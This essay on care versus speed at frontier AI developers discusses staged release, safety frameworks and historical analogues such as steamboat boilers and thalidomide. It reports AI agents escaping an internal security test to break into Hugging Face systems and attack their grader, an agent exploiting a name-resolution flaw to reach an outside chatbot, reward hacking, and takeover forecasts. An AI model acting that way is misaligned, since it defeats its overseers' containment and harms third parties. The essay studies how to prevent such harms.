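# Care and speed in AI development, and whether the harms of the transition can be prevented

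## What care and speed mean in AI development

Care, in AI development, is anything a developer gives up to reduce harm to others, such as time, money, computing power, features or market position. Speed is how soon a developer builds a more capable model and how soon people outside the company can use it. Care and speed conflict most sharply at frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the limit of current ability. These include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. A company is racing if it develops as fast as it can because its rivals do, or because they might. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

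A company can slow down at several points in a model's life, and its choice of when largely determines which harms it might prevent.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes how developers usually build a model. They first collect and clean an immense body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, a network of simple computing units adjusts the strength of its connections until it captures patterns in the data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they don't. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. They then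 join it to other software, such as a chat interface, web access and filters for harmful requests, and put it to use, often among their own staff first. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so leaving a finished model unused is expensive.

Outsiders see little of the period when only a developer's own staff can use a model, which Apollo Research (2025), an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, calls "internal deployment". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that this period typically lasts weeks or months. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*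 (2025) that testing before release does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. That was mostly a prediction at the time, but in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, models that act on their own with software tools, escaped a security test inside the company and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

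OpenAI's safety rules can slow both the development and the release of a model. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

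According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires both the model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before each move. The move from research to internal deployment is a large one because a model in research runs inside isolated computers without live internet access, while a model that employees use can reach the internet and company systems.

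A developer can also stop after its staff have begun using a model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how limited internal use of one model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. A developer has full control only until release. Afterwards it can still watch for abuse, tighten the filters or withdraw the product, but only if the model runs on servers it controls. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, nobody can recall it.

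Slowing down at one of these points does not change the others. A company that postpones a release keeps the model away from criminals and from employers who might replace staff with it. But if its own employees keep using the model and the next training run goes ahead, the danger inside the company does not change. A pause in training has roughly the opposite effect, since products already on sale remain available.

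### How developers pay for care

The costs come in at least five forms.

- Calendar time. METR received OpenAI's GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, four weeks before its release, and spent three of those weeks on active evaluation. That was apparently the longest documented window among recent models, writes miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. A 2025 standard called AEF-1 puts the time often necessary for a substantially new system at 20 business days or more, so the longest window on record only just met it.
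- Money. After the Hugging Face incident OpenAI rebuilt much of the computing environment in which it trains and tests models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", without a figure. A spokesperson said that the company would not pass the cost of safety monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, which leaves its own margins to absorb it.
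- Computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring consumes roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors, inference being the running of a model as opposed to its training. Put crudely, for every five chips that run a monitored model, a sixth watches it.
- Dropped features. In June 2026 Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model. Dianne Penn, a head of product management there, described the company as "deliberately more conservative" with that release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
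- Market position. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 came with guardrails against abuse. Then a smaller rival, Stable Diffusion, offered a similar service with many fewer limits and took much of the attention, an episode that Axios recounted in *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* in early 2023.

A developer cannot budget for lost market position as it can for the other sacrifices. If it decides to spend a month on testing or a fifth more computing power on monitoring, it knows roughly what it has committed, but how many customers leave in that month depends on what its competitors release. More engineers or chips can shorten a delay, and a delay loses customers if a rival ships first. Most of what outsiders know about these sacrifices comes from the companies, which have an interest in looking careful, so a phrase like "great cost" is weaker evidence than the 20 percent estimate.

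### Three kinds of harm and who bears them

Transition harm is harm that arises while a society moves to a new technology, unlike harm that persists once it has adapted. Three kinds matter here, and they affect quite different groups of people.

Accidents and misuse are the best documented harms. An accident happens when a system fails or does something nobody asked for, such as inventing facts, writing faulty code or breaking into a computer. Misuse happens when a person uses a working system to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues list scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent. They note that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use AI in their operations, though systematic data on how often any of this happens are scarce. Users bear some of the harm, but much of it falls on others, such as a woman who appears in a fake sexual image without ever having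 used the system, or Hugging Face, which had no part in the test that reached its servers.

Displacement harms workers whose tasks a model can do more cheaply. Early evidence in the same survey shows no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. This harm comes from products that work as intended, so testing for faults will not catch it, and the employers and customers who benefit are mostly not the people harmed.

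The third kind is catastrophe from loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. This would harm everyone, including people in countries with no AI industry, later generations and the developers' own families. Although the damage might be permanent, it counts as a transition harm because the danger arises while societies are still learning to control the technology.

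People disagree about how close the danger is. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but their evidence was from before December 2025, and the Hugging Face incident came later. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, read that incident as a warning about scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a swarm of more capable agents with the same disposition could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, but it shows that an accident and a catastrophe can start from the same fault and differ mainly in how capable the system is.

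### Misalignment, hazard and expected loss

The fault here is misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims or uses means its developers did not intend. This can happen without malice or an inner life. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever behaviour scores well, but the score only approximates what the developers want, so training can strengthen behaviour that scores well without doing what they want. Researchers call this reward hacking.

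Sometimes an AI agent pursues its assigned goal by means it should not use. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent was doing a training exercise that involved searching for information. To answer the question its trainers had set, it exploited a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses and sent the question to an outside chatbot, which its isolation should have made impossible. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to look three minutes after that, and the work stopped two and a half hours later, 日本時事新聞 reported. In the Hugging Face case, the agents strayed further from their task by attacking unrelated targets and trying to break into the program that graded them.

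Nobody can say in advance which month will bring a serious failure, so people who study such risks speak of a hazard, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Small hazards add up faster than intuition suggests. Take a hazard of 1 percent a month, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic and not an estimate. The chance of getting through one month is 0.99. The chance of getting through twelve in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 0.886, and the probability of disaster within the year is what remains:

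1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114, or about 11 percent.

A constant risk of 1 percent a month comes to slightly less than 12 percent over a year, because each month's risk applies only if the earlier months went well. Over five years, the probability reaches about 45 percent.

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If the disaster would cost $200 billion, an 11.4 percent chance of it each year means an expected loss of about $23 billion a year. Halving the monthly hazard to 0.5 percent lowers the yearly probability to 5.8 percent and the expected loss to about $12 billion. Safeguards that achieved this would be worth up to $11 billion a year to those who would suffer the loss, but the company that would have to pay for the safeguards is mostly not the one that would suffer it. The method works less well for the worst outcomes because nobody has a convincing price for human extinction.

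By the same arithmetic, slowing down lowers the total danger only if people use the extra time to reduce the monthly hazard by a larger factor than the number of months grows. If a slower pace halves the monthly hazard from 1 percent to 0.5 percent but doubles the dangerous period from 12 months to 24, the total probability is 11.3 percent, almost the same as before.

### From the 2023 pause letter to the autumn of 2026

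The public argument over speed took its modern form on March 22, 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter, which eventually had 31,810 signatories, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, with a government moratorium if the labs could not agree quickly, and proposed using the time to develop shared safety protocols under outside audit. It did not ask for a halt to AI research in general or to products already on the market, as the institute repeated in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The labs went on training. Google had reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared, to ship its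 AI projects more aggressively, and years of competitive releases followed. Companies also wrote safety policies during those years. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists among their shared features a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities arrive before the safeguards. Axios reported that Anthropic withdrew its own version in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if others continued. Seven months later, after the Hugging Face incident and with AI doing a growing share of the work of building its successors, Amodei called for a slower pace. He still thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he argued that researchers could learn plenty from the models of 2026. At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote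 in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, and also called for limits on how capable it becomes relative to people.

The heads of two leading developers now say publicly that speed is part of the danger, while their companies keep competing. Can anyone prevent the harms of the transition, and what should a developer give up to do so?

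## When a harm counts as preventable

A harm is preventable if some identifiable actor could have avoided it with the knowledge available at the time, and if avoiding it would have been worth the sacrifices required. Applying this definition means asking who could have acted, what they could have known, what sacrifices acting would have required, and which alternative course of events to compare with what happened.

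The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan is a fairly clear example of a preventable harm. The plant's owner, TEPCO, could have acted. It later admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, as the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012). PreventionWeb's *'Fukushima tragedy could have been avoided'* summarises two reports that judged the accident largely preventable. Better defences would surely have cost far less than losing the plant.

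People often call a harm preventable without saying what alternative they are comparing it with. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, the projected radiation deaths from Fukushima round to zero, but roughly fifty ill and elderly people died because of the evacuation. Those deaths were preventable in the sense that they would not have happened if the plant had never failed. But once it had failed, not evacuating might have led to a greater loss, since the evacuation is part of the reason so few people received a dangerous dose.

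The Hugging Face break-in also has an identifiable actor, because OpenAI ran the test its agents escaped from. The general danger was known, since METR had argued the year before that models could do damage before release. The obvious alternative was to run the same test in a better-sealed environment, like the one OpenAI built afterwards. The main open question is whether building it would have seemed worthwhile before the break-in.

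### Harms that developers can prevent only together

Other harms have no single actor who could have stopped them. Suppose four developers are each ready to sell a model that can imitate anyone's voice on the telephone, and banks need two months to change how they verify customers. If even one model goes on sale before then, criminals will use it to steal $900 million. Waiting would cost each developer $50 million in lost business.

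Waiting costs each of the four developers $50 million. If any of them sells, the criminals buy from it and the theft goes ahead, even if the other three have spent $150 million on waiting. If all four wait, they spend $200 million between them and prevent the whole theft.

The four developers together could have prevented this harm, as could a government with the power to make them all wait, but no single developer could have. Whether the four count as an identifiable actor depends on whether they had some way to act as one, such as an agreement that each could verify the others were keeping. Much of the disagreement over blame in such cases comes from people making different comparisons, each of them accurate. Each developer finds that its release made no difference compared with a world in which the other three release anyway, while the victims compare what happened with a world in which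 everyone waited.

The example is deliberately extreme. In practice, a fourth voice-cloning model would probably make the fraud cheaper or more convincing, so one developer's restraint would prevent some of it. A developer can also keep its research model inside its own computers, whatever its rivals do.

Three older arguments go further and hold that nobody, alone or together, can prevent certain harms of a new technology.

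### Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

Perrow developed his theory after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It has four premises:

1. Parts of every system sometimes fail, through bad design, faulty components, operators' mistakes or unexpected conditions outside.
2. In an interactively complex system, two or more small failures can combine in a way that no designer expected and no operator understands in time.
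3. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows so closely on another that a failure spreads before anyone can interrupt it.
4. Extra warnings and safeguards make the system more complex, which creates new ways for it to fail. Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, points to Chernobyl, where the test of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown.

If all four hold, a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will have a serious accident sooner or later, however hard its operators try. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the way the system is built, whether or not they are frequent.

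Perrow's concept of a normal accident is narrower than its reputation suggests, covering only accidents that happen even though everyone tries very hard to play safe. He therefore excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he attributed to management failures. He also thought people could do something about the accidents that do fit. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011), he asked whether some systems have so much catastrophic potential that society should not allow them to exist, and he favored abandoning existing nuclear plants. He thought a system could be made safer where engineers can divide it into modules, so that a failure in one does not cascade into the rest. A normal accident is inevitable only once somebody has decided to build the system in a form prone to such accidents and keep it running.

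The best reply comes from research on organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) draws on time the researchers spent aboard American aircraft carriers. A landing aircraft catches a cable, and crews must set four engines by hand to brake it according to its weight and speed. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Up to a dozen people listened in on each setting and reacted to anything unusual. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations if they saw a danger, and nobody would punish a false alarm. The crews also trained constantly. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by "only" two weeks to save money, the crew had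 to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

These findings may not apply well to AI. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the researchers picked organisations with good safety records and then credited those records to the practices they found there. Those organisations used stable technology that they understood almost completely, and safety was usually closely tied to the purpose of their work. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel a day's flying with little consequence. A frontier AI developer changes its technology every few months, does not fully understand it, and loses customers when it waits.

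Leveson and colleagues are equally critical of Perrow for sorting whole industries by complexity and coupling. They argue that engineers choose these properties for each system. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors with limited handovers and leaving enough space between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake. Such designs are often less efficient, which is why engineers don't use them everywhere. If Leveson and colleagues are right, the chance of an accident depends heavily on how much efficiency the builder will give up.

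*Viewpoint: Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* applied Perrow's framework to AI in 2023 and found that systems were already highly complex and becoming more so. But complexity alone doesn't show that an accident is inevitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that anyone who applies Perrow to a particular AI system has to identify the interactions that would cause the accident. Coupling is easier to assess, because one can compare how fast a failure spreads with how fast people can stop it. When an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot in September 2026, a person was looking at the problem within minutes, but the work continued for hours. That response was fast enough for an agent looking up an answer, but it might not have been for one copying itself to other computers. A developer can loosen the coupling by running fewer agents at once, cutting their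 access to the network or making them wait for approval, but each of these slows the work.

A developer can also do everything its safety rules require and still become less safe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how. An organisation under pressure to produce accepts a small departure from its standards. When no disaster follows, managers treat the departure as safe and accept a slightly larger one. Eventually the people urging caution have to prove that there is danger, although the burden of proof should fall on those urging speed. Barkett and colleagues find this pattern in the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argue that the same pressures operate at AI developers. Because they chose three well-documented failures, their cases show how this drift works but not how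 often it ends in disaster. The carrier studies have the opposite bias. Drift is a different problem from Perrow's. An outside evaluator with access and the right to publish might catch it, and Barkett and colleagues recommend one.

### Knowing too late to act

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a different reason in 1980 for thinking that societies cannot prevent much of the harm. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Once the harm is plain, companies have invested in the technology, customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A society may therefore learn what to change only when it is too late to change it. His best-known sentence, quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*, begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Shen (2026) argues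 that AI makes the dilemma worse because developers revise it quickly, nobody can see clearly how it works, and it spreads across many sectors at once.

Collingridge thought control was still possible, but Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that the many scholars who cite the dilemma mostly neglect his remedies. He advised decision-makers to choose options that they could correct quickly and cheaply, to prefer many small units over a few huge ones, and to keep several technologies available so that they never depended on one. He also warned that rivals who agree on what the future looks like will compete to reach it first and stop exploring alternatives. He distrusted projects with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. By these criteria, a product built on frontier AI is flexible, because its developer can change a filter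 in an afternoon, but the data centres and training runs behind it are inflexible.

Staged release puts his advice into practice. A developer gives a model to a small group, watches what happens, and widens access only if the results are acceptable. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 10,000, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice. A trial with 1,000 users has about a 10 percent chance of revealing the problem. With 50,000 users the chance is over 99 percent, and the expected number of people harmed is five. Releasing the model to 100 million people at once would raise the expected number to 10,000. OpenAI got some of this benefit by trying a model on its own staff first.

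The method works for harms that appear quickly and in proportion to the number of users. It is much weaker against slow harms, such as a fall in hiring over several years, and against misuse by criminals, who are unlikely to be among the first trusted users. It cannot help when the first failure is too large to recover from, or when the developer has already published the model's weights.

Experience with other technologies suggests that the dilemma is real but more severe for some than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that governments have managed risks fairly well when the way a technology causes harm is familiar, even if the technology is new. They have also coped with poorly understood risks when a few competent organisations controlled the source. The article lists AI among the harder cases because the term covers many different capabilities, which makes it easy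 to aim a rule at the wrong thing.

That is a good reason to separate the harms. Banks know how telephone fraud works and can prepare for voice cloning before it arrives. Loss of control has no precedent, but only a handful of companies do the work that might cause it. In that respect, the work resembles early experiments in genetic engineering, which scientists halted in the 1970s while they assessed the danger. Public agencies funded much of that research and could attach conditions to the money, but private companies pay for most frontier training, so governments would need other means of control. By the article's own account, the good outcomes in its research cases may have been luck.

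### Disruption as the price of progress

The remaining argument is the one that people in business and politics use most readily about jobs. They argue that technology makes societies richer by replacing old ways of working with better ones, and that this harms the people who made a living from the old ways. Nobody can have the gain without the harm, and the gain is larger, so they conclude that the harm is worth accepting. In their view, calling it preventable amounts to wishing for progress without change.

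This argument has considerable merit. Refusing change also has victims, and *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*, on the blog Soft Machines, argues that a failure to innovate can be irresponsible too. But the case for accepting disruption conflates it with suffering. Disruption, in which a kind of work disappears or changes, may be inseparable from the technology. When a translator loses her income at 55 and then her flat, her suffering also depends on whether anyone replaces that income.

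If an invention brings a society $10 billion in benefits and costs 20,000 workers $100,000 each, the workers lose $2 billion in total. The people who gain could repay all of it and keep $8 billion. Economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they pay nothing. This test is named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. Anyone who uses the size of the gain to excuse the harm therefore also shows that there is enough money to make up for much of it. Larger promised benefits from AI make it harder to excuse leaving the workers with the losses.

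Even if the gains from AI are large enough to cover the losses, compensation is hard to carry out. Somebody has to work out who lost a job to AI and who lost it to a recession, and the winners may live in another country. Money also doesn't replace everything that people get from an occupation. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable parties, whereas its harms tend to be delayed and spread out, so the people with the most at stake early on are mostly the winners. That makes compensation harder still. These are reasons to expect that some suffering will go uncompensated, but it is still avoidable, and a government with the power to tax is usually better placed to prevent it than any one developer.

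### Amodei's dice and the case for not building

The same dispute arises over AI catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the risk depends heavily on what builders and governments do, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether criminals can use a model for a cyberattack depends on its safeguards and how well the developer has tested them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what happens inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei accepts that the risks will never reach zero, but writes that "with the right choices, we can make them very small." He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build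 powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. He describes it as the view that competent operations and moderate caution will be enough. He notes that Amodei has to hold this view, because Anthropic's strategy of leading the field while setting an example makes no sense otherwise. Mowshowitz grants that careless builders can make the risk much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. But he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for much more capable systems.

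The objection succeeds because Amodei's position contains two claims, and the dice passage supports only the weaker one. The weaker claim is that builders' choices affect the risk, and the stronger is that the right choices make it very small. Suppose, for illustration, that careless development carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe and the most careful development anyone knows how to do carries 20 percent. Care would then halve the risk, but a one in five chance of catastrophe would remain. To support the stronger claim, Amodei would need evidence about how well the best available methods work on systems that nobody has built yet.

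In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worked on AI risk long before ChatGPT, argue that the best available methods would fail for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. Training only selects for behaviour that scores well, so they say nobody can reliably tell what such a system will pursue in circumstances unlike its training. In their view, a superintelligence with aims even somewhat different from the intended ones would have both reason and ability to take resources that people need. They add that developers can practise only on systems too weak to take over, so their methods must work the first time on one that is strong enough.

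That last step is Collingridge's dilemma in its most severe form, because the harm becomes obvious at the moment control ends. Yudkowsky and Soares reach a conclusion similar to Perrow's, that some systems should not exist. They think governments can prevent the catastrophe by enforcing a worldwide halt, but that developers cannot prevent it by being careful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom answers that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds superintelligence. His reply identifies a drawback of a halt but does not refute their view of the danger.

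Good behaviour by current models does little to settle this, because both sides more or less expect it. Suppose the next model has a 90 percent chance of passing its safety tests if Amodei is right and an 80 percent chance if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. If it passes, someone who thought the two views equally likely should move only from 50 to about 53 percent in Amodei's favour. A result with a 70 percent chance on his view and a 20 percent chance on theirs would move the same person from 50 to about 78 percent.

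Results of that kind would have to come from jumps in ability. Developers could record in advance which of their safety methods they expect to work on a much more capable model, then check whether those methods do. It would strongly support Amodei's view if the methods held up over several such jumps without repair, and count against it if each jump brought failures that the old methods missed. The failures that OpenAI found during internal use fit the second pattern, although the company noticed them while it could still act. Researchers could also train a hidden aim into a model and ask a second team, which doesn't know the aim, to find it. Amodei's case relies on developers being able to see inside their models, so the second team would have to keep succeeding as the models become more capable.

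The causes of accidents are also evidence. If investigators keep finding that a developer skipped a known precaution, more care would have helped, but if systems fail even when everyone has taken every known precaution, Perrow's pessimism looks better founded. This evidence would not fully satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, who hold that success with weaker systems is little evidence about the first one able to take over, so their view is hard to refute with any safe experiment. Amodei's view is easier to test, since he has said that Anthropic would stop if it changed its mind. But he does not say what result would change it, and until the company does, outsiders cannot tell which failures would count against its view.

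## What earlier technologies show about preventing harm

One way to test whether a harm was preventable is to compare how much of it occurred in places or periods where people handled the same technology with more or less care. Steamboat boilers, thalidomide, airliners and leaded petrol all allow some version of this comparison. None of these comparisons is a clean experiment, because the more careful place or period usually differed in other ways too.

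### Steamboat boilers, 1817 to 1860

Steamboats opened the American interior to trade, but their boilers often exploded. *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports* estimates that these explosions had killed more than 2,000 people by 1838.

Engineers had some of the remedies for boiler explosions early. In 1817 Philadelphia's city council set up a panel that couldn't settle why boilers exploded, but still recommended testing them and fitting a second safety valve, locked to prevent tampering. The state legislature ignored the advice, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Congress required both measures 35 years later.

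In between, Congress reacted to disasters. After the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60 people, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the popular theory that boiler water turned into explosive hydrogen (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*), but few people on the rivers ever heard of the findings.

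The *Moselle* explosion near Cincinnati killed 151 people in April 1838, and that year Congress passed its first boiler law, which required owners to have their boilers inspected twice a year. But the law gave inspectors no criteria, and their only income was the $5 the owner paid for each inspection, so many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The law also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. Langlois and colleagues found no effect of this law on explosions.

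In the eight months before Congress passed another steamboat safety law in 1852, seven explosions killed more than 700 people, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*. This time the government paid the inspectors. They had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which exposes a weak boiler without blowing it up. They could also order changes at any time and license engineers and pilots.

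Explosions then fell sharply, though they had been falling for decades. On the western rivers, the yearly figures that Langlois and colleagues compiled average about 44 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–1829, 8 in 1848–1852 and 2.3 in 1853–1860. Much of the early improvement came from mechanics and boatbuilders. Boilers mostly exploded at or near docks, because the pumps that fed them water stopped when the paddle wheels did. By 1852 many boats had a separate pump that kept working while the boat was loading.

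To isolate the effect of the 1852 law, Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward. Multiplying their projected rates by each year's traffic gives about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the actual 47. At roughly twelve deaths per explosion, the average for those years, the difference is about 1,000 lives.

That estimate is probably too high, since the projection starts above the average for the five years before the law. The projected rate was also more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. If the projection is about right, the law mostly brought forward improvements that boatbuilders would have made later. That is still a good reason to pass it, because people who die before an industry improves don't benefit from the improvement.

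### Thalidomide in West Germany and the United States

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in October 1957. West Germans could buy it without a prescription, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Taken in early pregnancy, it could stop a child's arms and legs from forming properly, and damage the ears, eyes, heart and other organs. It harmed about 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*.

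Before Grünenthal heard that thalidomide caused birth defects, doctors reported nerve damage in patients, and some wanted the drug put on prescription. *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy* (Ruthenberg, 2016) quotes an internal document from April 1960 in which Heinrich Mückter, the company's head of research, wrote that "everything must be done" to avoid a prescription requirement. By that winter, the drug brought in almost half of the company's turnover. On November 15, 1961, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz telephoned Mückter with evidence of the birth defects. Grünenthal withdrew the drug twelve days later, the day after a newspaper published the suspicion. More than 900 further victims were registered in 1962.

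In September 1960, the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired physician and pharmacologist, because it looked easy. If she did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. In her first reply, on November 10, she called the application incomplete, according to MDDUS's *Saving Marilyn*. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* recounts that her husband, also a pharmacologist, described one part of it as "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon". In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage. She came to suspect that the company had known about the damage and kept quiet, and in May she wrote to tell them so. In a memoir quoted in WTOP's *She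 stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024), she recalled that the company's representative thought her letter "slightly libelous". Kelsey kept asking for evidence until the company gave up in March 1962.

Thalidomide still reached Americans, because the approval rule covered sales but left clinical trials largely unregulated. Richardson-Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for what it called clinical trials. About 20,000 patients took them, at least 207 of them pregnant, and 17 reported having children with deformities, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

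How many children did Kelsey save? At West Germany's rate per head of population, about 16,000 American children would have been harmed. Canada, which licensed the drug much later than West Germany, had at least 56 cases when Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* reported on it in 1962. At that rate the American figure would have been about 560. The true number probably lies somewhere between, and the price was that Americans went without one more sedative for a little over a year. (A good drug held back for as long can cost lives.)

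Whether Grünenthal could have prevented the disaster is less clear. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, considers the question unresolved, because testing standards were low and people still dispute what the company tested and when it knew. Mice, the usual test animals, are also less sensitive to the drug than rabbits or people. But even if the company didn't know about birth defects, nerve damage was reason enough to stop selling the sedative over the counter. Sweden, which required a prescription from the start, had somewhat over 100 affected children, or about 14 per million inhabitants, compared with about 90 per million in West Germany. Requiring a prescription may have prevented much of the harm, though Swedish doctors still gave the drug to pregnant women.

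Kelsey worried about the use of thalidomide in pregnancy, but she had no proof that it harmed unborn children. Her caution worked because she insisted on good evidence of safety, and while she waited, proof of harm came from children born in Germany, where the drug was already in use. If every country had delayed, that proof would have had to come from tests on pregnant animals of a suitable species, which nobody required at the time.

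### The long fall in airline deaths

In a 2024 study of airline safety, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra put the worldwide risk of death at one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell by about 97 percent, halving roughly every nine years.

An early example is the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, which entered service in 1952. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline stopped its Comet flights while engineers, who had not found the cause, made dozens of changes to fix whatever might have been wrong. Flights resumed in March, and about two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

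This time the British authorities grounded the aircraft until they had an answer. Investigators put a complete fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate thousands of flights, until the metal cracked. Repeated pressurisation had weakened the cabin. A public inquiry published the findings, so every manufacturer could use them. De Havilland suffered heavy commercial losses. Its redesigned Comet entered service in 1958, the same year as Boeing's larger 707, which took most of the market.

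Airlines also learned to exchange news of accidents that nearly happened. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no reliable way to tell TWA's. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. The aviation regulator agreed to waive penalties for most people who promptly reported an unintentional violation. International rules similarly direct accident investigators to look for causes, not to assign blame.

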